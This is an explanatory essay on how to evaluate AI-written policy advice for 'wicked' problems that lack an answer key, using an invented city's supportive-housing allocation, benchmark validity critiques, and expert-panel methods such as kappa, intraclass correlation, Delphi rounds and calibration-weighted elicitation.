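# Evaluating AI Decision Support on Problems With No Agreed Answer

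## Why wicked problems defeat ordinary accuracy tests

Decision support informs a choice that a person or institution still makes. Examples include a forecast for a harbour master and a consultant's memo to a city council. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now write such memos on request. Some of the questions people ask them have no answer that everyone concerned would accept, such as where to put a shelter, how heavily to police a neighbourhood, or which of four applicants should get a flat. Advice on these questions is hard to evaluate because evaluators normally test an AI system by comparing its answers with the correct ones, and here nobody has a list of correct answers.

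### How a benchmark works

The usual accuracy test for an AI system is a benchmark. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, describes a benchmark as a combination of test data and scoring measures that represents a task and lets researchers compare models. Each item in the test data pairs an input with a desired output. The desired outputs make up the ground truth, which is the set of answers the evaluator treats as correct. A scoring rule, or metric, turns the comparison between the system's outputs and the ground truth into a number.

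The simplest metric is accuracy. Write yᵢ for the system's answer to item i and gᵢ for the ground-truth answer. Over n items,

accuracy = (number of items where yᵢ = gᵢ) / n

A system that gets 170 of 200 chemistry questions right scores 0.85. To calculate that score, an evaluator needs the correct answer to every question, and somebody has to supply those answers. Eriksson and colleagues point out that people always help create ground truth, even when a machine runs the whole test. In chemistry this does little harm, since any competent chemist can check the answer key and correct it.

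Some tests don't require a single right answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as guidance for outside testers. The guidance distinguishes questions with set answers from open-ended evaluations, which allow many correct responses. Testers often grade open-ended evaluations with a rubric, a written list of criteria. A rubric is still an answer key, though a looser one, because whoever writes the criteria has already decided what a good response contains.

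Testers also have to show that a benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure, a requirement known as construct validity. Benchmarks have a poor record on this, even for abilities that sound straightforward. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) is a systematic review of 445 language-model benchmarks. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), the review found that more than half used a contested definition of the concept under test, or none at all, and that slightly under half offered no evidence or argument for their validity. "Good advice on housing policy" is a more contested concept than most of those the benchmarks test. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective.

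### Tame problems and wicked ones

One explanation of why some questions have no answer key comes from planning and is much older than language models. In *Wicked Problems*, a two-page editorial for the journal *Management Science*, Churchman (1967) reported an idea from a seminar by Horst Rittel, a colleague at the University of California. Rittel had proposed the name "wicked problem" for social problems that are poorly formulated, where the information is confusing and many clients and decision-makers hold conflicting values. Churchman added that proposed solutions to such problems often turn out worse than the symptoms.

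Six years later, Rittel and Webber (1973) set out the full theory in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*. They asked why the American public had turned against planners, social workers and highway engineers just as those professions seemed to be getting good at their jobs. They argued that the professions had finished the easy work, such as paving streets and piping in clean water, where almost everybody agreed on the goals. The remaining questions were about who gets what, and the professions kept treating them as engineering problems even though a diverse public disagreed on the answers.

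Rittel and Webber called engineering-type problems "tame", meaning that they have a clear goal and solutions that people can check by agreed criteria. Their examples are solving an equation, working out the structure of an unknown compound, and forcing checkmate in five moves. A "wicked" problem has no definitive formulation, no final test of a solution, and no agreed judge of what counts as solved. They considered nearly every question of public policy wicked, from the route of a freeway to the rate of a tax. They offered "tricky" as one synonym for "wicked" and did not mean that the problems are evil. They thought it morally objectionable for a planner to treat a wicked problem as tame.

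A tame problem can still be hard. Mathematicians may spend a century trying to prove a theorem, but the problem is tame because once a proof exists, others can check it line by line. Even a small quarrel, such as one over a playground's opening hours, can be wicked.

### An invented city with 100 places and 400 applicants

A hypothetical city has 100 places in supportive housing, which combines help with the rent and social services. Because 400 people have applied, 300 will go without however the city chooses. The housing department asks an AI system to compare three rules for allocating the places. Rule A, vulnerability, gives them to the applicants whom an assessment finds most at risk if they stay homeless. Rule B, expected benefit, gives them to the applicants whom a place should help most. Rule C, waiting time, follows the order of application. The system writes a memo, and the city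 council votes on which rule to use.

Three applicants, equally invented, show where the rules part company when a single place is left.

| Applicant | Chance of having a home in two years, with a place | The same chance without a place | Gain from a place | Years on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 10% | 50 points | 1 |
| Q | 90% | 30% | 60 points | 2 |
| R | 80% | 45% | 35 points | 6 |

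If the department measures vulnerability by an applicant's prospects without help, rule A picks P. Rule B picks Q and rule C picks R.

Each rule can be defended. Supporters of A can point to the programme's purpose, since the National Academies' *Permanent Supportive Housing* (2018) describes this kind of housing as meant for the most vulnerable and disadvantaged people in the country. Supporters of B will answer that even with the place, P has a 40% chance of having no home in two years, and that the city would do more good by giving the place to Q. Everybody understands a queue, and it doesn't require officials to judge how badly off anyone is, but it rewards people who happened to hear about the list early.

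Real cities face versions of this choice, and Los Angeles leans towards A. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) describes a system there that classes people who score from 8 to 17 on an assessment as high risk and gives them priority for supportive housing. Researchers have also begun to study how language models handle such questions. *Street-Level AI* (2025) and *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) both drew on help from community partners in homelessness services.

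### What the evaluator loses

Rittel and Webber list ten properties of wicked problems. They wrote the list for planners, but it also comes close to describing what a benchmark needs and wicked problems lack.

An ordinary accuracy test requires a fixed question, but a wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because describing it requires already having some solution in mind. For example, if the cause of poverty is a lack of skills, the problem lies in the schools. If the cause is poor health, the problem lies in the clinics. Each diagnosis already suggests a remedy. Every wicked problem can also count as a symptom of another one, and people can explain it in many ways. The explanation they choose determines the kind of remedy they look for. Rittel and Webber remark that the level at which an analyst settles a problem depends on the analyst's self-confidence and not on logic.

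In the invented city, the department has asked how to ration 100 places. Suppose the AI system replies that the council should spend the money on rent subsidies for 250 people instead. Some readers would call this the best advice in the memo, and others would say it fails to answer the question. People disagree in this way outside the example too. *The Future of Housing for the Homeless* (Eide, 2025) connects the growth of supportive housing in the United States, to around 400,000 units, with Housing First, a philosophy that treats permanent housing as the solution to homelessness. Someone who doubts that philosophy will also doubt that the department is asking the right question. In an ordinary accuracy test, the author of each item decides what the question is and what counts as an answer before the system is tested.

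Wicked problems also have no stopping rule. Unlike a chess player, a planner cannot tell when the problem is finished, and stops when time, money or patience runs out, saying that the plan is good enough. Graders of a policy memo likewise can give credit for discussing the effects on hospital admissions and on the neighbours, and whether next year's applicants will exaggerate their troubles to score higher, but nothing in the problem determines where the rubric should end, and a rubric that only adds points will favour the longest memo.

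The list of options is open as well, because no criterion can prove that somebody has identified every possible solution to a wicked problem. Rules A, B and C, for example, do not include a lottery. *Allocation of the Limited Subsidies for Affordable Housing* notes that some American jurisdictions use lotteries to allocate places on the waiting list itself, and cites a San Francisco development where 6,580 people applied for 95 apartments. The council could also mix the rules, giving 70 places to the most vulnerable and 30 to those who have waited longest. A multiple-choice question that offered only A, B and C could not give a system credit for proposing a fourth rule.

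An evaluator can always measure the effects of a solution to a wicked problem, but no measurement is final. After two years the department can count how many tenants still have a home. After five years the count may look different, and by then the policy may have changed who applies, what landlords charge and how the neighbourhood votes. Rittel and Webber compare a solution's effects to waves that keep spreading for an unbounded time, so that later harm can outweigh an early success.

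The city also cannot run the trial again. Every solution to a wicked problem is a "one-shot operation" because nobody can undo its effects on people's lives. The council cannot house 100 people under A, note the results, make them homeless again and try B. Evidence from elsewhere is of limited help because each wicked problem is essentially unique. A city that copies San Francisco's subway may find that its own commuters behave differently in a way that changes the result. This is a problem for benchmarks in particular, since an average over 200 items is meaningful when the items are of the same kind, and Rittel and Webber deny that wicked problems can be grouped into kinds that share principles of solution.

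They probably overstate the case here. Pesch and Vermaas (2020), in *The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber's Dilemmas*, observe that officials now routinely present new policies as experiments, pilots or "living labs". The invented city could learn something from a pilot in two districts about how tenants fare under each rule. But the pilot would still be an experiment on people who live with the result, which is why the last property on the list is that the planner has no right to be wrong. Unlike scientists, who do not blame one another for a failed hypothesis, planners answer for the effects of what they do, including the harm to an applicant whom the system wrongly ranked 101st, even if the ranking was 95% accurate.

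### Many judges and no rule of correctness

The third property on the list, that solutions to wicked problems are good or bad rather than true or false, undermines accuracy testing most. Rittel and Webber say that people with different values reach different verdicts, but they also make a claim about authority. Many parties are equipped, interested or entitled to judge a solution, they write, and "none has the power to set formal decision rules to determine correctness".

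Experts disagree about tame problems as well as wicked ones. Disagreement makes a problem wicked only when the people who disagree recognise no procedure that could show one of them to be mistaken. If two chemists disagree about the structure of a compound, a third can apply criteria that all of them accept. When doctors disagree over a diagnosis, a later test will often show who was right.

Stakeholders in the invented city disagree about which option is best. They include anyone whom the decision affects or who has a right to judge it: the 400 applicants, the caseworkers, the hospital, the neighbours and the taxpayers. A nurse who treats frostbite every winter may favour A, the budget officer may favour B, and a man whom officials have told to keep waiting every year for six years will want C. All three can have read the same files and done the calculations correctly.

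The council has the power to make A the policy, but its vote doesn't make A correct. Nor does the vote prove the budget officer wrong to prefer B, as a chemical analysis can prove a formula wrong. An evaluator who uses the council's choice as the answer key is therefore treating a decision as a fact.

When people disagree about which rule should decide a case, an accuracy score measures agreement with whoever wrote the answer key. Suppose an evaluator asks AI systems which applicant in each of 100 pairs should get a place, and two selection rules, A and B, favour the same person in 60 pairs and different people in the other 40. One system always follows A, and another always follows B. If officials who believe in A write the key, the first system scores 100% and the second 60%. If officials who believe in B write it, the scores are reversed, although neither system has changed.

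Rittel and Webber argue that expert judgement, the obvious source for an answer key, does not necessarily lead to better outcomes. It may make the reasons for a choice and its consequences more explicit, but experts are also players in a political game, with their own visions of what is good. Pesch and Vermaas argue that readers have paid too much attention to the ten properties of wicked problems and too little to the dilemmas underlying them. The first dilemma is that no theory of what is good for society has everyone's agreement. Another is the tension between a population's diversity and its demand for equality.

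In Los Angeles, for example, housing goes to different racial groups at equal rates, but Black tenants of supportive housing return to homelessness more often than others, according to *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*. People can reasonably call this system fair because access is equal or unfair because results are not, and better data will not settle which kind of equality should count.

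The argument holds even if morality is more than a matter of taste. Levine's blog post *can AI solve “wicked problems”?*, written while teaching Rittel and Webber's article, sets out several theories of value questions. In one theory, these questions have right answers that a computer could in principle work out, and utilitarianism is one candidate method for finding them. But as Levine says, nobody has settled which method is right. So even if the choice between A, B and C has a true answer, the evaluator cannot put it in the key, because no stakeholder can establish it in a way the others must accept.

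Because wicked problems have no agreed answer, an evaluator who wants to compare AI advice with a standard must choose one, such as a panel's verdict or the opinion of citizens after they have discussed the matter. Any such substitute for ground truth is called a reference standard. Unlike with ground truth, the evaluator must justify the choice of people and procedure.

### Objections to the theory

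The concept of wicked problems has been enormously popular and has attracted many critics. Turnbull and Hoppe (2018), in *Problematizing ‘wickedness’*, reject it on philosophical and practical grounds. They argue that the policy sciences already had better ideas about public problems before 1973, and that what Rittel and Webber called wickedness varies in degree. They call it problematicity and understand it mainly as political distance between the people inquiring into a problem. In their view, problematicity is high only while the parties keep that distance wide, and partial answers and negotiation can reduce it.

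*The politicality of problem structuring*, by Hoppe and Turnbull, argues that a problem is a judgement some people make about a gap between what is and what ought to be, so wickedness cannot be a fixed property of a class of problems. The paper draws on Herbert Simon, who held that most problems start out ill-structured and that the well-structured ones have been turned into exercises by long professional work. On this view, problems vary in how certain the relevant knowledge is and how far people agree on norms. A problem is structured when both are high and unstructured when both are low. In between are problems where people share a goal but do not know how to reach it, and problems where the knowledge is solid but values conflict.

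Other objections concern how many problems fit the description. In *Are wicked problems really so wicked?*, Peters and Tarpey (2019) surveyed policy experts and found that they saw few problems, if any, as having all the attributes of wickedness. Peters and Tarpey conclude that the concept does not sort problems well, although single attributes remain useful for understanding a problem and designing a response. The survey recorded perceptions, but this is less of a weakness if Hoppe and Turnbull are right that perceptions are a large part of what a problem is.

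*The wicked, wicked problems*, from the Institute for Futures Studies, argues that the idea of wicked problems rests on an outdated pessimism about the social sciences. *Wicked tendencies in policy problems* (2017), by contrast, examines climate change, genetically modified food and hydraulic fracturing, three issues with abundant scientific evidence, and concludes that any policy problem can show wicked tendencies however much science is available.

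Much of this criticism is fair, and the division into tame and wicked problems is too clean. Rittel and Webber introduced it as a "cartoon". But treating wickedness as a matter of degree does not give the evaluator an answer key. Scoring an item requires an agreed answer, and a single missing attribute is enough to prevent one. The housing case could fail most of the tests for full wickedness. The council has a deadline, which serves as a stopping rule; few rules are under discussion; and everyone may accept for this year that the question is how to ration 100 places. But as long as the stakeholders disagree about what the places are for, the pairwise test above still gives a score of 100% or 60%, depending on who wrote the key.

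Politics can close the gap, as Turnbull and Hoppe would reply. If the council adopts A and defines vulnerability by a published score, many questions then have answers, including which 100 people rank highest, and an evaluator can test the AI system in the ordinary way. The test will usefully measure how faithfully the system applies the council's settlement, but it will be valid only as long as the settlement lasts. Turnbull and Hoppe themselves say that such structures are temporary and that surprises or shifts of power break them open. An election could therefore make the benchmark obsolete even if no applicant's circumstances had changed.

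### Facts, predictions and value judgements

The theory of degrees gives evaluators a reason to examine the parts of a piece of advice before giving up on testing it. Problems vary along two lines, knowledge and norms, and so do the parts of a single memo. According to a post on the LSE Impact Blog (2022), governments can quickly settle some issues, where the evidence is agreed and values hardly conflict. Evaluators can likewise settle some sentences in a memo even when its overall recommendation remains in dispute.

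| Part of the advice | Example from the housing memo | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | "There are 400 applicants, and 90 have waited more than five years." | The city's records |
| Prediction | "Under B, 85 of the 100 tenants will still have a home in two years." | A count in two years, if the council chooses B |
| Value judgement | "Preventing the worst harm matters more than housing the most people for good." | Nothing that all stakeholders accept |

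Factual claims have ground truth even when the problem, like homelessness, is wicked. If the memo puts the number of applicants at 350, it is wrong. Misreading the housing law or adding up the scores incorrectly would also be an error.

Predictions have answers that nobody can look up when the predictions are made. Some of these answers become known later, but only for the option the council chooses. If the council chooses A and the last place goes to P, nobody will ever observe what Q would have done with that place.

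Value judgements are the part with no answer key, and improving the other two parts does not supply one. Even if every percentage in the table for P, Q and R were exact, the three rules would still pick three different people. Knowing everything that will happen to the applicants does not settle who should get the place. More research can narrow a dispute that turns out to be about the forecast, but it is less useful to the nurse and the budget officer, who accept the same forecast.

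A real memo mixes predictions with value judgments. Predicting "expected benefit" requires someone to decide what counts as a benefit. In the table, it is the chance of having a home. If the department counted deaths avoided instead, P might well gain more than Q, and rule B would pick P. Rittel and Webber saw the same problem in the mathematical planning models of their time. Before a computer can search for the best solution, someone has to construct the measure of performance, and they considered this the wicked part. "Vulnerable" also combines facts with value judgments. An applicant's score of 9 on the Los Angeles assessment is a fact, but the weights behind the score and the decision to start priority at 8 are choices.

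An evaluator can break sentences like these into parts, at least roughly, and test each part by a suitable method. But facts tend to fill the test because they are easy to check and machines can do the checking. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automating grading creates pressure to select whatever a machine can score, and that testers may end up favouring a proxy over what they set out to measure. Suppose 38 of the housing memo's 40 checkable statements are right, and the evaluator reports 95%. A council member who sees that figure on the cover will very likely take it as a mark for the recommendation, which nobody has tested.

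Churchman described the same move in a 1967 editorial. Specialists in operations research, the mathematical study of how to run organisations, would carve off part of a wicked problem, solve that part, and leave the rest to a manager. Churchman thought it more accurate to say that they had tamed the problem's growl, so that it no longer showed its teeth before it bit. He doubted that admitting what they had left out was enough, because months of data collection and a large computer program give the impression that most of the problem is under control, even when the specialists state the caveat. A percentage on the cover of a memo gives the same impression with less effort. Churchman asked whether informing a manager means protecting oneself legally or reaching a shared understanding of what remains untamed. For someone reporting test results to a council, a shared understanding would require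 at least setting the untested value judgements beside the score, in the same size of type.

### Advising and deciding

Whether advice is good is a separate question from who may act on it. Levine finds three sources of wickedness in Rittel and Webber's list: the difficulty of learning about unique and tangled situations, the moral choices involved, and responsibility or legitimacy. Levine suggests that a very capable model might do much about the first by modelling a wide swath of society, but legitimacy is a different problem. When Levine asked ChatGPT whether AI could resolve wicked problems, it said no, because AI "can optimize for values, but it cannot choose them in a legitimate way".

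Levine does not fully agree with the chatbot. Levine tentatively suggests that an AI model resembles a social institution, such as a market or a body of law, because it takes in a vast amount of human material and processes it by rules. Institutions deal with disagreements about values all the time. People will be able to get answers to wicked problems from AI systems, and when current models decline to answer, it is because their makers have so far chosen that. Levine worries that people will accept the answers because they come instantly and at low cost, and because people's own answers are not definitively better. People would then lose their role as the ones who decide, which has value in itself.

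The comparison with institutions is limited. A court's ruling binds because a constitution set up the court and because the losing side can usually appeal. A language model has no such authority unless somebody grants it. The council in the invented city could do so by voting to let the system's ranking stand. The ranking's legitimacy would then come from the vote, and a higher benchmark score would not add to it. Similarly, the council has the right to choose C even for poor reasons, but having that right does not make the reasons better.

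Decision support, by definition, leaves the choice with the council, but in practice the system can come close to making it. A list of 400 names with a line drawn under the hundredth is advice on paper, but if the staff have a week to act and no record of how the system weighed one applicant against another, they can do little except sign it. A memo that gives the best case for each rule and separates the forecasts from the value judgements leaves more to decide. It also fits better with Rittel and Webber's preference for planning as a process of argument. An evaluator would have to watch the council members work with the memo to see whether they use that freedom.

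## Expert panels

The city's evaluator could get a reference standard for the housing memo by asking housing experts to grade it. Medical researchers often test AI systems this way, and some researchers have begun to do the same with policy advice. Convening a panel is fairly easy, but its verdict can be hard to interpret, especially when the members disagree.

### How a panel evaluation works

Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, tested whether language models could write useful recommendations on social security in China. They started with the 61 papers that one Chinese journal published in 2024, removed those with little evidence or only vague recommendations, and drew 10 from the 28 that remained. They cut the recommendations out of each paper, gave the rest to OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and asked each model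 to propose policies. Three experts then read each shortened paper and ranked three sets of recommendations, the paper's own and one from each model.

DeepSeek-R1 came first on 9 of the 10 papers and GPT-4o came last on 9. Both models are now old, so the method is more interesting than the ranking. Each step of the method can change the result: choosing experts, hiding who or what wrote each answer, asking for scores or rankings, measuring how much the experts agree, and combining their verdicts.

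Studies differ in whom they count as experts. Ke and colleagues used specialists in social security. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared chatbot replies with popular Reddit comments on self-discipline. They recruited 161 raters by occupation through an online work platform, and teachers, recruiters, therapists and personal trainers qualified. They call these raters experts but acknowledge that they may not technically be.

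Evaluators hide authorship so that experts do not reward or punish a text for coming from a machine, but removing the name is often not enough. Ke and colleagues noticed that the models wrote in bullet points and the human researchers in paragraphs, so they had DeepSeek-R1, one of the models being evaluated, condense the human text into bullet points. They then asked a separate group of people to check that the meaning had survived. The panel later praised DeepSeek-R1 for specific measures and numerical targets, and condensing the human text may have removed some of that kind of detail. Kumar and colleagues also hid the labels, but their raters still flagged the chatbots' replies as AI-written far more often than the human comments.

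Experts can grade answers with a rubric or rank them. HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics in which each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A rubric shows where an answer lost points, but it also limits the panel to the criteria its author thought of, which is why Ke and colleagues set none. The weakness of ranking is that the result depends on the question raters are asked. In a second study, Kumar and colleagues had the same 49 raters rank the same four pieces of advice twice. A Reddit comment that a language model had polished came first when raters were asked which advice was best overall, but a GPT-4o reply polished in the same way came first when they were asked which would do the most good over the following months.

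In the last step, Ke and colleagues converted each expert's ranks into points and averaged them, but they published no figure for how far the three experts agreed. The averages could have given the same nine first places out of ten even if one expert had preferred the human version every time. A council that saw only the ranking would not know that the experts, in their written comments, found DeepSeek-R1's proposals more systematic than the human ones but also costlier, riskier and harder to carry out.

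### Measuring agreement

Inter-rater agreement is how often graders agree, usually corrected for the agreement expected by chance. The correction matters because if two housing experts each mark the same 100 memos as acceptable or not, and both accept most of them, they will often agree even if neither reads the memos.

| | Second expert accepts | Second expert rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
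| First expert accepts | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| First expert rejects | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

They agree on 50 + 20 = 70 memos, so the observed agreement is 0.70. To find the agreement expected by chance, suppose that each expert kept the same overall rate of acceptance but handed out the verdicts at random. Both would accept a given memo with probability 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.4225, and both would reject it with probability 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.1225. Together that makes 0.545. Cohen's kappa, the most common corrected measure for two graders, compares the two figures:

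kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.70 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) ≈ 0.34

By chance alone, the experts would have disagreed on 45.5% of the memos, and they actually disagreed about a third less often than that. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Kappa can be low even when experts agree on most cases. Suppose two experts review 100 memos. They both accept 86, and each rejects a different 7 of the other 14. They agree 86% of the time, but chance agreement is about 87%, so kappa is slightly below zero. Their agreement shows that they both accept most memos, not that they can identify the same bad ones. An evaluator should therefore publish the full table of accept and reject counts, or at least the raw agreement alongside kappa.

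For scores on a scale, researchers usually report an intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, with the rest coming from the graders. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent. If r is the ICC for a single grader, the ICC for the average of k graders is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

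Averaging several experts' ratings can raise the intraclass correlation (ICC) a great deal. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), a study of diabetes advice, the ICC was 0.272 for one clinician and 0.529 for the average of three, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. Readers need to know whether an ICC describes one rater or an average. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) reports high agreement among five experts, with ICCs from 0.748 to 0.940, but these describe the average of all five. By the same formula, the lowest corresponds to about 0.37 for a single expert.

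A difference between two systems' scores may mean very little without a measure of how closely the experts agree. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts scored analyses that AI wrote with and without an added set of instructions. The analyses with the instructions scored an average of 0.39 points higher, but the two experts' scores for the same analysis differed by an average of 0.67 points.

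### Disagreement that more information would remove

Low agreement has several possible causes, which call for different responses. HealthBench involved enough physicians for these causes to be studied in detail. Its developers reported that physicians agreed with one another between 55% and 75% of the time about what a chatbot's reply had achieved, and that a language model doing the grading agreed with physicians about as often. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) investigated where the disagreement came from by analysing 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians about whether a particular reply met a particular criterion.

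The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. This looks better than HealthBench's own range, probably because a raw count includes many easy cases that nearly every physician passes. About 77% of all judgements were passes, so two physicians who passed replies at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. These totals give a kappa of about 0.36, close to the value for the two invented housing experts.

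Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variation in the physicians' verdicts among its sources.

| Source of variation in the verdicts | Share |
|---|---|
| Which physician was judging | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the physician was applying | 15.8% |
| Everything else, mostly particular to the case | 81.8% |

The first figure is tiny, so little of the disagreement comes from some physicians being stricter than others. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Rewriting the rubric would not help much either. The choice of criterion has a fair amount of influence on whether replies pass, but it explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. Most of the disagreement is specific to the combination of physician, criterion and reply. Some of it may be inconsistency in a physician's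 own judgments, but the amount is unknown because no physician judged the same case twice.

The study did find one cause of disagreement that evaluators can address. In a separate exercise, groups of physicians labelled some of the users' questions by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question left out information or was ambiguously worded, 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Physicians seem able to agree on whether a reply handles an open medical question well, but they disagree more often when they have to guess at the patient's circumstances. However, these labels account for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better-written cases would leave most of it in place.

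Values may still play a part, because the labels did not identify cases in which physicians wanted different things for the patient. An unsettled medical question is a question of fact, and physicians can agree on what a good reply to it would do even if nobody yet knows the answer.

### Disagreement over values

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, found that psychiatrists wanted different things from AI replies. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies from language models to invented messages about mental health. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and the likelihood of harm, without knowing which model had written it. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes going over the rubric together and comparing practice scores. Agreement was still poor on every quality, with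 single-rater intraclass correlations from 0.087 to 0.295. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm, where the stakes were higher, than about replies on attention disorders.

The lowest figure was for boundaries, meaning how clear a reply was about the limits of what an AI system can offer. One psychiatrist, called Expert C in the paper, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies. Expert C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that Expert A scored 4, a pattern too regular to be the result of carelessness.

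The psychiatrists explained their ratings in interviews afterwards. Expert C gave high marks only to replies that explicitly reminded the user they came from an AI, not a professional. For Expert A, it was enough that a reply suggested professional help and was not presented as therapy. Expert A cared most about avoiding direct harm, while Expert B worried that a safe but cold reply would make someone close the chat and never ask for help again. Expert C stressed how much depends on the user's culture and circumstances. Expert B said there is no objective test for a good response. All three positions are defensible, and no further fact about the replies would show one of them to be wrong.

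Three psychiatrists trained in the United States cannot represent their whole profession, and Jafari and colleagues do not claim that they do. Some of the disagreement also looks more like the kind found in HealthBench. Expert B had to imagine the person receiving each reply, and told the interviewers, "I might imagine a different person than you do." A fuller description of the user would have reduced that problem, but it would not have settled whether an AI system must disclose that it is an AI.

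The two studies seem to conflict, since which physician gave the rating hardly mattered in HealthBench but mattered a great deal in Jafari and colleagues' study. This is probably because the researchers asked for different kinds of judgement. Jafari and colleagues had psychiatrists rate broad qualities, so each psychiatrist had to decide what good boundaries are. HealthBench's physicians gave a yes or no on a specific criterion, and whoever wrote that criterion had already made the value judgement. Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge that this format may hide differences between people.

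A rubric for the housing memo could do the same thing. If one criterion is "The memo gives priority to the applicants at greatest risk", a nurse who favours rule A and a budget officer who favours rule B will both tick it for the same memos. Their kappa will be close to 1, but they will still disagree about whether a good memo should give that priority. High agreement shows that the rubric's wording is clear, but the graders might not have chosen its criteria themselves.

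An evaluator can often find out whether a panel disagrees about facts or values by supplying the missing information and asking again. Suppose ten housing experts split five to five over a memo that recommends rule B, and several of those against it doubt the forecast that 85 of the 100 tenants will still have a home in two years. The evaluator shows them records from a similar programme in which 84 of 100 did, and three of them change their minds, so their disagreement was about a fact. The evaluator then asks the two who still oppose the memo what evidence would change their verdict. If one of them answers that no retention rate could justify passing over the applicants in most danger, that disagreement is about values, and the evaluator can stop collecting data for that expert.

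### Averages and anonymous rounds

The simplest way to combine the experts' scores is to average them. If the experts are all estimating the same quantity and their errors are independent, the errors tend to cancel out. But when the experts disagree because their values differ, the average may be a position that none of them holds. Jafari and colleagues call averaging a policy choice because it produces a compromise that no psychiatrist on the panel would apply to a patient.

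Averaging ratings over a larger panel makes disagreement among the raters harder to see. The single-rater ICC in their study was 0.269 over all eight qualities together. By the formula above, the average of 30 similar psychiatrists would have an ICC of about 0.92, which counts as excellent, even though any two of them would disagree as much as before. The high ICC would mean only that another 30 psychiatrists from the same population would produce nearly the same average.

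The evaluator could instead let the experts talk. Discussion spreads information, but it also gives influence to whoever talks most and pressures everyone to conform. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to let experts exchange views with some of that pressure removed. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes its three features. First, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously. Second, the organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers, typically the median and the range of the middle half, and the experts answer again, often over several rounds. Third, the group's final answer is a statistic, such as the median of the last round, so the group can reach a result without anyone having to give in.

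Dalkey tested the method on students, using questions whose answers could be looked up, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. Answers varied widely in the first round and drew closer together in the second, and the median became more accurate more often than not. Repeating the questions without feedback brought no such improvement. In one comparison, anonymous groups came closer to the truth on 13 of 20 questions and face-to-face groups on the other 7. That result could be due to chance, but similar experiments had similar results. Sackman (1974), also at RAND, reviewed the method against the standards of social experiments in *Delphi Assessment* and judged it unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

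The larger difficulty for wicked problems is that Dalkey's experiments covered only factual questions. Organisations were already using Delphi to set and weight goals, but Dalkey conceded that it was much less clear what would make those results valid. Dalkey suggested treating a value judgement as an estimate of some "correct" answer only if it passed several tests. Individual answers should not be spread evenly or bunched at opposite extremes, they should move closer together after feedback, and two similar groups should reach similar results. Dalkey noted that some evidence already showed people's personal value judgements hardly moving at all.

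Suppose six panellists in the invented city divide 100 points among vulnerability, expected benefit and waiting time, and give vulnerability 80, 80, 75, 25, 20 and 20. The median and the mean are both 50, though nobody chose a number near 50. If the answers look the same after three anonymous rounds, the panel has two camps, and the organiser should report both. If the answers converge, the organiser needs to ask why, because the panellists may have learned from each other's reasons or grown tired of being outliers.

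### Weighting experts by their accuracy

Averaging and Delphi both count every expert equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have shown they can estimate well. Colson and Cooke (2018) explain it in *Expert Elicitation*. Alongside the questions of interest, each expert answers a set of calibration questions from the same field. The analysts know the answers to these, or soon will, but the experts do not. In the invented city, a calibration question might be how many of the 120 people housed in 2021 still had a home in 2023.

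For each question, the expert gives three numbers that the truth should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The range from the lowest to the highest should therefore contain the truth nine times out of ten. If the truth falls outside three ranges out of ten, the expert may have been unlucky, since an expert whose ranges are right would miss at least that many about 7% of the time. For five misses, the chance drops to 0.2%. The score for statistical accuracy is based on probabilities like these. A second score favors narrow ranges, because a range like "between 5 and 115 tenants" is nearly always right but too wide to be useful. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, but experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight.

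Analysts have used the method on policy questions. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), experts estimated how prices would change after Britain left the European Union, and the calibration questions came from past changes in food prices. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, collected 49 studies with 516 experts. Only 133 of the experts, about a quarter, were accurate enough to pass a conventional statistical test, so choosing a panel by job title is risky.

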